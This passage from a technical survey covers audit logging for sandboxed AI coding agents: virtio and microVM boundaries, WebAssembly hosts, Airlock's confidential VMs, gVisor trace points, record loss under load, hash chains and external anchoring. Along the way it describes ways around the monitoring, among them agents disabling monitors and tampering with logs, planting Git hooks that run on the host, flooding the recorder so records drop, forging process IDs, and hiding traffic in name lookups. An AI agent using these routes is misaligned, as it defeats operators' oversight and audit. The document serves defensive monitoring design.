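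Virtual machines commonly exchange data with the host through virtio, a standard for simulated devices. As *Airlock* explains, each virtio device has two halves: a driver in the guest's kernel and a second half that usually runs on the host. The driver puts a request in memory that both halves can access, adds its location to a queue and signals the other half. That half reads the request, performs it, writes the answer into the shared memory and signals back.

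If a virtual machine shares the project folder through virtio's file-system device, the test runner's `openat` turns into several requests. The guest's kernel first sends the host a request to look up the name `settings.ini` in a folder identified by a number, and the host returns a number for the file. The kernel then sends requests to open the file by that number and to read a certain number of bytes from a certain position. These requests use the format of FUSE, a Linux interface for file systems that run as ordinary programs. A log of them names files and can show reads and writes that Ostia's host-side process never handled. But the logger has to keep track of which number stands for which path, and the guest's kernel can answer repeated reads from its own cache without sending a request.

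When a program reads or writes a file on the virtual machine's own disk, the host typically receives requests for numbered blocks, with no file names in them. If the installer writes its libraries to that disk, an auditor could find them there afterwards, but couldn't easily tell when each one arrived or which program wrote it.

The choice of shared files therefore greatly affects the log. Docker Sandboxes offers three arrangements. A direct mount lets the agent edit the developer's folder in place, so every change crosses the boundary. In clone mode, the host shares the repository read-only and the agent works on a private copy inside the microVM. A sandbox can also run with no shared folder. Clone mode protects the developer's files better than a direct mount, but it hides the agent's edits from the host until they leave the microVM in some other form, such as a push.

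For the connection to the package index, the guest's kernel handles the `connect` call as usual and sends the traffic out through a simulated device. Docker's proxy on the host checks the destination against its policy, makes the outgoing connection and can log it. UDP is blocked unless the user enables an experimental feature, and ICMP, which `ping` uses, is always blocked. The proxy also adds login credentials to the headers of HTTP requests, so the real credentials never enter the microVM. To do this, it must be able to read the requests, so it can log more than an address and a port.

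Neither half of the host's record identifies the program that made a request. A FUSE request includes a process number and a user number, but the guest's kernel supplies them, so they are unreliable if the agent may control that kernel. An operator can run an eBPF observer inside the virtual machine, as AgentSpy does, to identify the program behind each request, and then check the observer's log against the host's record for missing files or connections.

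The microVM also has ways out besides files and network connections. Docker Sandboxes can forward the host's SSH agent, a program that holds login keys and signs with them on request. When `git` pushes the fix, it can request a signature through the forwarded agent, so the log would show no read of the key file. Supported AI agents can also reach outside tools through a gateway for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for calling such tools. Some of these tools run on the host with the host's permissions, and the files they open won't appear among the microVM's file requests. A complete record has to combine the logs of the file device, the network proxy, the SSH agent and the gateway.

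A harmful action that starts in the guest can also finish later on the host. Docker warns that the agent can edit Git hooks, which are scripts that Git runs automatically, and that these edits don't appear in `git diff` output. OpenAI gives a similar example for Codex: an agent could alter a code formatter installed in the project, and the developer's editor would later run it outside the sandbox. With a direct mount, the host layer can record the write to the hook or formatter, but the altered code then runs as an ordinary host process, which the log of the guest doesn't cover.

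The trusted components here are the hypervisor, the host's kernel, the host's half of each device and the network proxy. The record can survive a takeover of the guest's kernel, but only if the recorder runs outside the guest. OpenShell's earlier design could run sandboxes as virtual machines, but it put the supervisor inside the sandbox with the agent. An attacker who took over the guest's kernel could stop the supervisor from logging, although the entries it had already pushed to the gateway outside would remain.

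### A WebAssembly runtime

WebAssembly is a portable format for compiled programs. A WebAssembly program, or module, runs without a guest kernel and cannot make system calls. It has its own block of memory and can call only the functions that its host supplies. A runtime translates the module into machine code and adds the restrictions that keep it within its memory.

A typical host supplies one function for opening a file and another for reading from it. The test runner, compiled to WebAssembly, would call the first function with the name `settings.ini`. The runtime would copy the name out of the module's memory, check it, open the file on the host and return a number. Each later read would also be a call to the host, so the runtime can log every read with its size, whereas Ostia's host-side process logs none. For the network, the host may supply a function that connects to an address, one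 that performs a complete HTTP request, or nothing. If it supplies the HTTP function, the log would record the installer's contact with the package index as a request for a particular web address.

Because the host defines the whole interface, someone can list and check every entry. *Governed MCP* (Son, 2026) does this for Anima OS, an experimental operating system in which AI agents run as WebAssembly modules above a gateway in the kernel. A module can call 18 host functions. Fifteen go through the gateway's checks, and the other three only read information. The 20 registered MCP tools also go through the gateway, which logs every decision. An earlier version of the paper claimed complete coverage of 123 paths. After rebuilding the test, Son replaced that claim with a count of 59 paths, six of which reach files or other resources without passing through the gateway.

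All six are ordinary system calls that Anima OS offers to native programs, so a WebAssembly module can't use them. This is good evidence that a small, explicit interface is easier to cover than a conventional one, even for the same programmer working on the same kernel. But it is also the main difficulty with this position for coding agents, because shells, compilers, `git` and most test runners are native programs. The host can offer a function that runs a shell command, and Anima OS has such a tool, but the log then records only the command, much like the transcript. Recording what the command does takes another host layer underneath.

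Son trusts the kernel and Cranelift, the compiler that turns the modules into machine code. If Cranelift compiled a memory check incorrectly, a module might be able to read or change memory outside its own block. Son also leaves check-to-use races out of scope, although the gateway evaluates a path as text before a tool resolves it.

### A separate confidential virtual machine

All the positions so far rely on the host's kernel being trustworthy. *Airlock* starts from incidents in which AI agents escaped from containers and virtual machines, and from audits that found agents disabling monitoring and tampering with logs. If an agent gets out of its virtual machine and takes over the host, a supervisor on that host is no safer than one inside the guest. Airlock therefore treats the host as untrusted.

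Airlock uses confidential virtual machines, whose memory and processor state the hardware protects from the host that runs them. It uses Arm's version of the technology, and AMD and Intel have their own. The agent runs in one virtual machine, the *workload machine*, and the host layer that supervises it runs in another, the *Airlock machine*, so in this design the host layer isn't on the host. Sharing one machine would protect both from the host, but it wouldn't protect the host layer from the agent.

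| Component | Where it runs | What it does | Trusted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI agent and everything it starts | Workload machine, in a container | Works on the user's task | No |
| Broker | Workload machine, in the same container | Starts the agent and intercepts its socket calls | No |
| Launcher | Workload machine | Creates the container on request | No |
| Gateway | Airlock machine | Takes policies, credentials and tasks from the user | Yes |
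| Compute driver | Airlock machine | Has the launcher create the container, then starts the supervisor | Yes |
| Supervisor | Airlock machine | Checks and opens network connections, and inserts credentials | Yes |
| File backend and policy engine | Airlock machine | Decide on file requests and carry them out | Yes |
| Agent ledger | Airlock machine | Keeps the log and copies it to an outside service | Yes |
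| Realm Management Monitor | Firmware under both machines | Isolates the machines and carries signals between them | Yes |
| Operating system and hypervisor | Host | Allocate memory and processor time | No |

The broker, gateway, compute driver and supervisor are OpenShell components that Airlock adapts. Airlock's main addition is the connection between the workload machine and the Airlock machine. The host normally runs one half of each virtio device, which would put it in the middle of every file and network request. Airlock runs that half in the Airlock machine instead, and the driver runs in the workload machine. The two machines exchange data through memory that only they can access, and the firmware delivers their signals without involving the host.

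The firmware sets up this region according to two policies, one for each machine. Each policy identifies the other machine by a hash of its initial state, including its kernel. The firmware checks that the policies agree and that the hashes match its own measurements. It then maps the shared region into both machines, removes any memory the workload machine shares with the host, and blocks it from sharing more. Nobody can change an installed policy. An attacker who controls the workload machine's kernel therefore can't use shared memory to open a second channel to the host. The policies are also part of the Airlock machine's attestation, so an outsider can check them.

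There are two devices: one for files and one for sockets. The workload machine has no disk, and even its root file system comes from the file device. Reading `settings.ini` takes these steps:

1. The test runner calls `openat`, and the workload machine's kernel turns the call into FUSE requests.
2. The driver writes each request into the shared memory and signals the Airlock machine.
3. The file backend passes the request to the policy engine, which has a list of the paths each user may read or write.
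4. If the engine allows the request, the backend opens the file in a folder on the Airlock machine's disk. It doesn't follow symbolic links that lead out of that folder.
5. The engine remembers the file's permissions from the moment of opening and applies them to later reads and writes.

Unlike in Docker's microVM, the installer's library files have no private disk to go to, so they also reach the Airlock machine as requests with file names, which a log can record. Caching in the workload machine still hides repeated reads. The policy covers every process in the workload machine, including the broker and those running as administrator, while Landlock's rules in OpenShell restrict only the agent and its children. As in any virtual machine, the workload machine's kernel supplies the user and process numbers in a request, so they could be false. The engine uses the user number to choose which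 rules apply, so an attacker who controls that kernel could presumably send a more privileged user's number. The rules that Airlock loads at startup still limit that user.

For the connection to the package index, the broker and supervisor work as they do in OpenShell, except that their messages travel through the socket device and the real connection leaves from a network card that the Airlock machine controls. Name lookups follow the same route. The supervisor always opens the connection to the broker, and the Airlock machine accepts no connections from the workload machine. An attacker who replaces the broker can forge requests, but the supervisor checks each one before opening anything.

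The real credentials stay in the Airlock machine. The agent receives fake ones, and the supervisor swaps in the real ones only in requests to endpoints that the user has approved. An agent that found another route to the network would have only the fake ones. The agent could still see the real credentials if a web service repeated them in its reply.

Airlock's guarantees depend on the user choosing sensible policies, and on the processor, the firmware and everything in the Airlock machine, including its Linux kernel. Physical attacks are out of scope. So is denial of service, because the host can always stop scheduling either machine. Some covert channels also remain, because the workload machine still contacts the host when it reads certain simulated device registers. If the two colluded, they could encode data in the values or timing of those accesses. Attestation shows which software the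 machines started with, but not whether an attacker has since taken it over.

Airlock's designers aimed for a small amount of trusted code, and whether they achieved it depends on what one counts. They added about 12,600 lines in all, 629 of them in the firmware. But the Airlock machine also runs a full Linux kernel and OpenShell's supervisor and gateway, which is far more code than Ostia's host-side process. The interface that a hostile workload can attack is small. It consists of two devices, with request formats that virtual machines already use, though a bug in the 2,201-line file backend could still give an attacker a way in. The case for Airlock's security rests on its design, and the experiments measure only function and speed. They ran on emulated hardware because no processor with Arm's confidential computing features was on sale when the researchers built the prototype.

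*Airlock* suggests moving the same functions even further away, to a data processing unit (a network card with its own processors), and Nvidia is developing this approach under the name Sentry. The policies, credentials and logging would then be on separate hardware. Designers would still have to ensure that every file and network request went through the card, and the card would be no better able than the Airlock machine to identify the program behind a request.

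### Trusted components compared

In the table, "the guest's kernel" means the kernel that answers the program's calls, which is the host's own kernel for a container and the Sentry for gVisor. The last column covers only entries written after an attacker takes control of that kernel, because a log already copied to another machine is safe in every case.

| Position | Unit observed | Trusted components | Does the record survive control of the guest's kernel? |
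|---|---|---|---|
| eBPF observer in the shared kernel | System call or kernel security check | Host kernel, recorder | No |
| OpenShell with broker and supervisor in two containers | Connection, or HTTP request for configured traffic; no record of permitted file reads | Host kernel, supervisor | No |
| gVisor | System call inside the Sentry; packets and a restricted set of calls outside it | Sentry, host kernel | Not the Sentry's own record; the host's coarser one does |
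| Virtual machine with the recorder outside | File request for shared folders, disk block for private ones, network connection | Hypervisor, host kernel, device backends, proxy | Yes, for whatever crosses the boundary |
| WebAssembly runtime | Call to a host function | Runtime and its compiler, host kernel | There is no guest kernel; the record fails if the module escapes the runtime |
| Airlock | File request, connection, name lookup | Processor, firmware, all software in the Airlock machine | Yes, and it also survives control of the host |

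## What does the host layer write down, and can it lose records?

gVisor's Sentry carries out the guest's system calls itself, so it can also report each one to a process outside the sandbox. Voznika (2022) announced this feature in *Threat Detection in gVisor* as a way to notice intruders. If a compromised web server made a script in `/tmp` executable, for example, the outside process could raise an alert or kill the container. An auditor needs the same reports but has to keep all of them, because a harmless-looking one may turn out to matter later.

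### Trace points and their fields

A trace point is a place in the Sentry's code that can emit a record. The sample listing in gVisor's *seccheck* (2025) has 973 of them. Most cover system calls, with one point where a call enters the Sentry and another where it exits. Others record events such as a container starting or a process being created.

Every system call has *raw* trace points, whose records contain only the call's number and its six arguments. For `openat`, those arguments include a pointer to the file name but not the name. Many calls therefore also have *structured* points, which fetch the text the pointer refers to and label each field. `open`, `openat` and `creat` share one structured format, which contains the requested path, the flags, the permissions for a new file, and the call's number to distinguish the three. A record from an exit point adds the result or an error code.

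| Fields | Examples | Collected by default? |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Requested path, flags, descriptor number | Yes |
| Optional | Full path behind a descriptor, data read or written, a new program's environment variables, a hash of its file | No, because they are large or slow to collect |
| Context | Time, process number and start time, process name, user, current directory, container ID | No |

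By default, a record of `openat` includes the path but not the time or process. An operator has to request the context fields separately for each trace point.

A session is the operator's list of trace points and fields. It also names a *sink*, the component that receives the records. The remote sink encodes each record in Protocol Buffers, a compact binary format, and sends it over a local socket to a monitoring process. According to gVisor's *Runtime Monitoring*, many sandboxes can share one monitoring process. Each sandbox has its own socket, so a malicious sandbox can't disrupt the others' records. The monitoring process writes to each socket once, to agree on a protocol version, and then only reads from it.

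### The example task as a log

The log below is an invented example for part of the running task, using fields that gVisor can collect. Its format is a shortened version of what gVisor's sample monitoring process prints. `E` marks an entry and `X` an exit, and the process number comes before the process name.

```
 1  10:02:11.104  E fork     40 bash
 2  10:02:11.105    clone    40 bash     new process 52
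 3  10:02:11.105  X fork     40 bash     result 52
 4  10:02:11.107  E execve   52 bash     /usr/bin/pytest  args: pytest tests/
 5  10:02:11.482  E openat   52 pytest   settings.ini  cwd: /work/app
 6  10:02:11.482  X openat   52 pytest   settings.ini  result 3
 7  10:02:11.483  X read     52 pytest   fd 3 (/work/app/settings.ini)  result 412
 8  10:02:11.490  E openat   52 pytest   /home/dev/.netrc
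 9  10:02:11.490  X openat   52 pytest   /home/dev/.netrc  error: no such file
10  10:02:14.020    clone    40 bash     new process 57
11  10:02:14.022  E execve   57 bash     /usr/bin/pip  args: pip install tomlkit
12  10:02:14.913  E connect  57 pip      fd 5  203.0.113.20 port 443
13  10:02:14.913  X connect  57 pip      fd 5  error: in progress
```

In line 1, the shell that the harness started makes a system call to copy itself. Line 2 comes from a trace point in the Sentry's process code and gives the copy's process number, 52. In line 3, the call returns that number to the shell. Process 52 then calls `execve` to load the test runner (line 4). Its name is still `bash` in that line because the test runner hasn't replaced the shell yet. From line 5 on, its name is `pytest`, so the `execve` must have succeeded, although this session did not record the call's exit.

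In line 5, the test runner asks to open `settings.ini`, and this name is combined with the current directory to give a full path. The call returns descriptor 3 in line 6, and a read through that descriptor returns 412 bytes in line 7. Next, the test runner tries to open `.netrc`, where some programs store passwords, but the file does not exist. In lines 10 and 11, the shell starts the package installer, which contacts the package index in line 12.

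**Attempts and outcomes.** If the session had covered only entry points, line 8 would look like line 5, and an auditor might report that the test had opened a password file. Houssel and colleagues note that recorders in the Linux kernel can likewise log a call at entry that the kernel then refuses. Refused calls help show what an attacker tried, but they don't belong in a history of what happened. Also recording the outcome roughly doubles the work per call for most kinds of eBPF program.

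Recording only exits takes less processing, but it can lose information. Falco, an open-source monitor that compares system calls with rules and raises alerts, removed the entry events for most calls to improve performance. This accidentally removed the exact path a program passes to `execve`, which only the entry event contained. That path can differ from the program that finally runs, for example when it is a symbolic link. Falco restored the path in version 0.43.0. An exit-only log also misses any call that was still waiting when its process died.

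Even an exit record may not show the outcome of a call. The connection in line 13 may still have succeeded despite the error. Programs often ask the kernel to connect in the background so that they can limit how long they wait, and the call then immediately returns the error "in progress". To learn whether the connection succeeded, the auditor needs a later record, such as a successful send on descriptor 5.

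Without the optional path, line 7 would contain only the descriptor number, 3. The auditor would have to work out the file from earlier records, including the parent's if process 52 had inherited the descriptor. Janus got this bookkeeping wrong for years. The Sentry can look up the number in its own table, and the resolved path describes the file that is actually open. If `settings.ini` were a link to a login key, line 6 would still contain the name `settings.ini`, but line 7 should contain the key's path.

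**Parents and children.** The record in line 12 identifies process 57 but not the shell command that led to it. Only line 10 connects process 57 to the shell, and a real installation can add several more generations of processes, such as a build script and a compiler. Linux also reuses process numbers, so the log of a long session needs each process's start time to distinguish two processes that were both numbered 57. Some harnesses have the container software start each command from outside instead of keeping a shell open. These commands have no parent inside the guest, and Voznika mentions that gVisor can distinguish them from other processes.

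### How records disappear before storage

The simplest cause of missing records is configuration, because the Sentry emits nothing for a trace point that the session doesn't list. Upwind, which sells a security sensor for containers, gives a sample session in its documentation that lists three trace points, all for creating processes and loading programs. With that session, the example log would keep lines 2, 4, 10 and 11 and lose every record of a file or connection. gVisor also has a setting that skips any trace point it can't find, so that one configuration can work with older and newer versions. Its developers warn that this may hide typos. With this setting, a misspelled `openat` would produce a log without opened files.

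The log can also miss records if a session starts too late. If an operator adds one to a running container, the log lacks the processes the program had already created and the files it had already opened. gVisor guarantees that no trace points are missed only if the session exists when the sandbox starts. Upwind's sensor watches a folder for new sandboxes and registers its session once one appears, so it may miss the container's first events. For an AI agent, these early records matter because they show which process the harness started and which file descriptors it passed on.

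By default, a container that has a session from the start will not run if gVisor can't set up the sink, for instance because the monitoring process is down. An operator can turn this check off, and then the container runs without a log if the setup fails.

Once the container is running, records can be lost if the monitoring process is slow or dead. The remote sink retries a failed write a limited number of times, doubling the wait after each failure up to a maximum, and then drops the record. gVisor's *package wire* (2025) specifies that every message header contains the number of records dropped so far. If the count is 17 in one message and 20 in the next, about three records are missing at that point in the stream, but the monitoring process can't identify them. The operator can also read the count from the command line, which is useful if the monitoring process has crashed.

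The count covers only records that the sink failed to write to the socket, so it does not change if the monitoring process reads a record and crashes before saving it. An outdated monitoring process may not recognise a new type of message, and gVisor's guidance is to ignore the resulting error. This keeps old software working, but an auditor would want the monitoring process to count these messages too.

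Losing one record can make many others harder to interpret. If line 10 were missing, the auditor could no longer connect the installer's records to the shell. Falco's process tree can likewise become outdated when events are dropped. Falco then queries the system for the missing details, which works if the process is still running, but a short-lived helper program may have already exited.

### Delay, drop or refuse

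When records arrive faster than the receiver can handle them, the host layer can make the program wait, drop records or refuse the operation. gVisor makes the program wait while it retries sending a record. If the waits start at 1 millisecond and double each time, five waits add 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 31 milliseconds per record before gVisor stops retrying. A package installation that produced 2,000 records while the receiver was down would take about a minute longer, and an AI agent's harness might time out the command before it finished.

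Linux Audit, the recorder built into the Linux kernel, gives operators a similar choice. When its queue is full, the kernel can pause to let the program that stores the records catch up (Linux manual, *audit_set_backlog_wait_time(3)*). If the queue is still full after the pause, the kernel can silently skip the record, write to the system log instead (the default), or deliberately crash the machine (Linux manual, *audit_set_failure(3)*).

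gVisor's code also allows refusal. A sink can return an error at certain trace points, and the operation then fails immediately. This is useful only before the operation takes place, because by the exit point of `openat` the file is already open. The monitoring process cannot request a refusal itself, since it never writes to the socket after the first exchange. An operator who wanted a strict rule of "no record, no operation" would have to write a new sink.

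| Response | Effect on the AI agent | What the auditor finds later |
|---|---|---|
| Delay the program | Commands run slowly or time out | The record, after an unusually long gap |
| Drop the record | None | A higher drop count, or nothing if the recorder drops silently |
| Refuse the operation | The command fails, and the agent may try another way | Perhaps no record of the attempt, but no unrecorded effect either |
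| Stop the machine | Everything stops | The records saved before the stop |

If an AI agent only makes mistakes, it is usually acceptable to drop a few records and count how many were lost. A hostile agent has some control over how busy the recorder is, so it may be able to cause those losses. Delaying or refusing system calls that can't be recorded then gives better evidence, but it also means that a broken monitoring process stops legitimate work.

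### Loss under load

Record loss is common in practice. *Towards an Open Format for Scalable System Telemetry* (Taylor, Araujo and Shu, 2021) compared three recorders collecting the same system calls from the same workloads. On an Apache web server with ten simultaneous clients, Sysdig wrote 7.5 million records, while go-audit, which uses Linux Audit, wrote only 194,000 because the kernel's buffer overflowed. *Ellipsis* (2022) reports that Linux Audit also lost events on a real-time system, where programs must meet deadlines, and that the incomplete log still took up a lot of storage.

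Houssel and colleagues measured loss more directly by running workloads with a known number of events, such as 50,000 process creations, and counting how many each recorder captured. Four systems that turn events into a graph of processes, files and connections lost 90 to 100% of the events in most workloads. One of the four, CamFlow, captured every process creation but lost at least 95% of the events in the other two workloads. A fifth system, eAudit, lost nothing, although it recorded 81 different system calls. It writes a plain stream of calls, keeps a separate buffer for each processor core, and leaves building the graph until later. This suggests that an audit recorder should save events first and analyse them afterwards.

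Most recorders collect everything through one shared program, so a process that produces far more events than the rest uses up capacity that the others need. In *Auditing Frameworks Need Resource Isolation*, Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2023) found that Sysdig dropped up to 90% of events in this situation. Recorders that kept everything slowed other applications by as much as 59.1% on average.

The paper's own recorder, NoDrop, gives every thread its own buffer. When the buffer is full, the thread must use its own processor time to process the records before it can continue. This mostly slows the busy process itself, while three popular applications running next to it slowed by only 4.0% on average. NoDrop lost no records. Compared with unmodified Linux, it slowed applications by 6.58% on average, slightly less than Sysdig did.

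All of these tests used heavy workloads on ordinary Linux, not gVisor's remote sink, so the percentages don't carry over directly. An AI agent spends much of its time waiting for the model, so its average event rate is probably far lower. But test suites and package installations produce bursts of events, and that is also when unfamiliar code runs. An operator should therefore test the recorder with a known number of events, as Houssel and colleagues did, and not rely on the average rate. gVisor has a tool that saves and replays a stream of records, which makes it easier to test a monitoring process repeatedly.

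### How much to record

The number of records depends mostly on how the log treats reads and writes. If it records the entry and exit of every system call, a program that reads a file in a thousand pieces produces 2,000 records for the reads alone. A log can also include the data itself, which gVisor offers as an optional field. This would show what the program saw, but the log would also contain every password and login key the program read, so it would need as much protection as the originals.

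At the other extreme, the log can record only that the program opened and closed the file. This takes a few records, but as with Ostia, the auditor can't tell whether the program read anything.

Taylor and colleagues propose a compromise called SysFlow. It combines the calls on one open file or connection into a single summary with a start time, an end time, the types of operation and the number of each. SysFlow writes the summary when the program closes the file or exits, and every 30 seconds if the file stays open. It still writes a separate record for each rarer action, such as deleting a file, renaming it or starting a program.

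| Workload | One record per call (Sysdig) | Summaries (SysFlow) |
|---|---|---|
| Apache web server, 10 clients | 7.5 million records, 62 MB | 819,000 records, 11 MB |
| Page ranking on Hadoop | 10.9 million records, 234 MB | 627,000 records, 16.4 MB |
| MySQL database, 1 client | 156 million records, 2,592 MB | 190 records, 0.09 MB |

The saving is very large for the database, which keeps a few files open and reads them constantly, but much smaller for the web server, where each short connection needs its own summary. A coding agent that installs packages and runs tests opens thousands of small files, so its savings would probably be closer to the web server's.

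Summaries omit the order of individual reads and writes. If a program had a login key and a network connection open during the same ten seconds, the auditor could see that it read the key and sent data, but not which came first. Taylor and colleagues accept this for most analyses and suggest examining the full stream live when more detail is needed.

Summaries also do little to prevent loss in the recorder. SysFlow can combine calls only after Sysdig's probe has delivered each one, and a gVisor monitoring process that summarised what it received would have the same limitation. To reduce traffic on the socket, the operator has to disable the trace points for reads and writes, which also removes the counts.

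### What can receive gVisor's records now

Until recently, Falco was the obvious receiver. Guerra, Susini and Jiménez Miras (2022) announced the integration in version 0.32.1, which let operators apply Falco's existing rules to programs inside gVisor. Falco's developers deprecated the integration in version 0.43.0 and removed it in version 0.44.0, in May 2026. They said that few people seemed to use it, that gVisor did not supply all the information Falco's event types need, and that the code required Protocol Buffers, which made Falco slower to build and harder to maintain. Falco 0.44.0 does not start if it finds the old gVisor settings, which is inconvenient during an upgrade but better for an auditor than a monitor that starts normally and records nothing from the sandbox.

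Falco encourages gVisor users to switch to another source of events, such as its modern eBPF probe. This advice is misleading for logging an agent, because a probe on the host records the Sentry's own system calls, not those of the program inside gVisor. Falco's earlier documentation gave this limitation as the reason for building the gVisor integration. In the notes for version 0.41.0, Falco's developers expected to move gVisor support to a plugin "sooner or later", but the announcement of version 0.44.0 doesn't mention one.

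gVisor's side of the interface still exists, so operators have other options. Upwind's sensor reads the stream and converts the records to the format it uses for eBPF events. It needs a special version of the software, and gVisor support is off by default. An operator can also stay on Falco 0.43, which still works with gVisor but prints a warning, though this means giving up later fixes.

Writing a receiver may be the best choice for an audit log. gVisor provides examples in Go and C++, and the C++ one already accepts connections from sandboxes and prints their records. An audit receiver doesn't need Falco's rules or alerts, but it has to check the size and format of every message, save each record before doing anything else with it, and save the drop count.

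## Can the log be trusted if the guest or the logger is compromised?

Suppose a receiver saves every gVisor record from the example task, and an auditor opens the log a month later. Three properties determine whether the auditor can trust it, and a log can have one without the others.

| Property | What provides it | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| The guest cannot alter stored records | Placement: the guest has no way to write to the store | An AI agent edits its own transcript |
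| Later alteration is detectable | Cryptography, together with a digest that somebody else keeps | An administrator removes a line and nobody can tell |
| The records were true and complete when written | Neither is enough: the recorder must also be sound and have correct information | A compromised Sentry reports a harmless file name |

### Keeping the guest away from the records

gVisor's monitoring process runs outside the sandbox, so a program in the guest cannot delete a stored record, and neither can an attacker who controls the Sentry. But that attacker decides what the Sentry sends from then on.

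gVisor's instructions for writing a monitoring process assume that this has already happened. They do not treat the Sentry as trusted, so the monitoring process must validate every message and give every field a fixed maximum size. gVisor's developers also kept the protocol simple, using a type of socket that marks where each message ends. These precautions matter because a parsing bug could let an attacker move from the Sentry into the process that holds the log, and then the guest could alter stored records after all. They can't establish that a record is true, though. If the test runner opened a login key and the Sentry reported `settings.ini`, the message would pass every check.

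*Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) also puts the records that a harness writes in a store that the AI agent cannot modify. An attacker without write access to the store can still flood the recorder with events or steer the agent onto a path that nobody logs. The paper also excludes from its threat model an operator who can rewrite the store, and this placement does not protect the records from such an operator.

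### Hash chains

A hash function H turns an input of any length into a short digest of fixed length. SHA-256, a common choice, produces 256 bits. Changing one character of the input gives an unrelated digest, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same digest. A hash chain uses such a function to tie each record to all the earlier ones:

`h_i = H(h_(i-1) || r_i)`

Here `r_i` is record number i, `h_i` is the digest stored with it, `||` joins two pieces of data end to end, and `h_0` is a fixed starting value. Each digest depends on the one before, so `h_4` depends on the first four records.

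The next table shows a log of four records, with made-up digests of four characters each. The last column gives the correct digests after someone changes record 3 to `notes.txt`.

| i | Record | Original digest | Digest with record 3 changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `pytest` opens `settings.ini` | a91c | a91c |
| 2 | `pip` connects to 203.0.113.20 | 5e07 | 5e07 |
| 3 | `curl` opens the login key | c4d2 | 19ae |
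| 4 | `curl` connects to 198.51.100.7 | 80bf | d36b |

If the attacker changes record 3 but leaves the stored digests alone, a verifier computes 19ae, finds c4d2 in the log and reports a break at record 3. If the attacker also replaces c4d2 with 19ae, the break moves to record 4, where the verifier computes d36b but finds 80bf. Once the attacker replaces 80bf with d36b, the chain is valid even though it records a history that did not happen. Anyone who can write to the whole log can do this, because the hash function is public and needs no secret. Only someone who had kept a copy of 80bf elsewhere would notice the change.

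Removing the end of the log is even easier. Mahaboob Ali, Delhibabu and Nelson (2026) point out that the first part of a valid chain is also a valid chain, so a log cut off after record 2 looks exactly like a log that only had two records. The verifier in *BioFirewall*, their system for screening AI-generated plans for genome editing, can therefore check the latest digest and the number of records against copies kept elsewhere. In the released version, however, the same administrator controls both the verifier and the log, so the chain detects accidental damage and tampering by ordinary users, but not a rewrite by the administrator.

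An operator can erase sensitive data from a log without breaking its hash chain if the chain hashes a digest of each record's content instead of the content itself. *aiAuthZ* (2026), which authorises AI agents' tool calls from a separate machine, builds its chain this way. Erasure is useful if a log includes data that programs read, since that data may include passwords.

Adding a secret key to the hash stops an attacker who can write to the log but does not have the key. But the logger needs the key for every new record, so an attacker who takes over the logger gets the key too. *VCT* (2026) describes Schneier and Kelsey's solution, which is to keep changing the key. An attacker who breaks in at noon then finds only the current key and can't forge the morning's records, a property called forward integrity. *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging* (2025) proves a similar guarantee for its own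 recorder, XLog. An auditor can detect truncated or forged logs on a compromised machine and still identify the unaltered records before the first change. Changing keys does not protect against an operator who kept the first key and can derive all the later ones from it.

In Anima OS, Son's gateway starts a new chain of audit records at each boot. An auditor could therefore verify every stored chain without learning that an entire session was missing.

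### Anchoring digests outside the machine

Anchoring means sending a digest to an outside party that will keep it unchanged. If an outside store has held 80bf since 10:03, a rewritten chain that ends in d36b won't match it. The digest protects all records up to that point but no later ones. Dai and colleagues, in the study of harness transcripts described earlier, used a public timestamping service for this.

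A logger often anchors the root of a Merkle tree, which lets an auditor check one record without seeing the others. Let `d_1` to `d_4` be the separate digests of the four records. The root is `H(H(d_1 || d_2) || H(d_3 || d_4))`. To prove that record 3 belongs to the tree, its holder supplies `d_4` and `H(d_1 || d_2)`, and the auditor recomputes the root. In a tree of 1,024 records, the proof needs only ten digests. *NovaFabric* (2026) notes that Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for website certificates, already uses these trees at internet scale.

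The outside store has to be append-only, accepting new entries but never changing old ones. Azure Confidential Ledger is a commercial example. Microsoft runs each ledger on at least three identical machines in hardware-protected environments, and designed the service so that even its own staff can't alter an entry. Users can get a signed receipt for each entry. According to Microsoft's *Azure confidential ledger write transaction receipts*, the receipt proves that the ledger stored the entry, because it contains the digests needed to recompute the Merkle root and a signature on that root.

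Two risks remain. The first is that an administrator can delete a whole ledger, which Microsoft cannot recover, so the person who administers the log should not also administer the ledger. The second is a dispute with the company that runs the store. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) raises this risk for Amazon's CloudTrail, which protects cloud logs with digests. CloudTrail requires users to trust Amazon, so the digests are poor evidence if Amazon is a party to the dispute.

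### Airlock's ledger

*Airlock* combines hash chains, Merkle roots and anchoring. Its agent ledger is a program in the Airlock machine, the confidential virtual machine that serves the workload machine's file and network requests. The ledger keeps four kinds of record:

| Kind | What it contains | What an auditor learns |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | Each file or network policy that Airlock loads, with its hash | Which rules applied to a decision |
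| File decision | Each file request and whether Airlock allowed it | Which files the workload used or tried to use |
| Connection | Each new connection that the sandbox opens, with its destination | What the AI agent asked for |
| Egress | Each connection and name lookup that leaves the Airlock machine | What actually left |

To limit the volume, the ledger combines the reads and writes on an open file into one record, but it records every creation, renaming and deletion separately. For network activity, it keeps only metadata, such as the destination and when the connection opened and closed, and it does not record inbound traffic.

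The records reach Azure Confidential Ledger as follows:

1. The agent ledger writes each record in a fixed format, numbers it and adds the SHA-256 hash of the previous record.
2. It groups the records into windows, which last two seconds by default, and computes a Merkle root for each window.
3. It sends one entry per window to the outside ledger. The entry identifies the sandbox and the current boot, and contains the range of record numbers, the root and the latest digest in the chain.
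4. It also copies the records themselves into the entry, in order, until the entry reaches the outside ledger's limit of 8 KiB. If some do not fit, it adds a count of them for each source.
5. The outside ledger returns a signed receipt, which the agent ledger stores with the window.

When nothing happens, the agent ledger still writes a heartbeat record every ten seconds. Without heartbeats, a verifier couldn't distinguish an idle AI agent from a ledger that had stopped. The host can still prevent new records by not scheduling the Airlock machine, but the missing heartbeats would show that something was wrong.

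A new HTTPS connection opens only after the outside ledger has stored the entry that covers its record. The agent ledger closes the two-second window immediately for such a connection, but anchoring still causes a short delay. The Airlock machine serves file accesses at once and anchors their records later, with the rest of the window.

Airlock treats HTTPS differently because nobody can undo a connection once it has left the device. The same is true of plain HTTP requests and name lookups, but Airlock lets both go out before it anchors their records. Name lookups can carry data. *Tracekit Box* (Ghosh, 2026) recounts a September 2026 case in which an OpenAI research agent reached an outside chatbot by hiding its traffic in lookups. Because of the delay in anchoring, Airlock's records of such lookups are less well protected than its records of new HTTPS connections.

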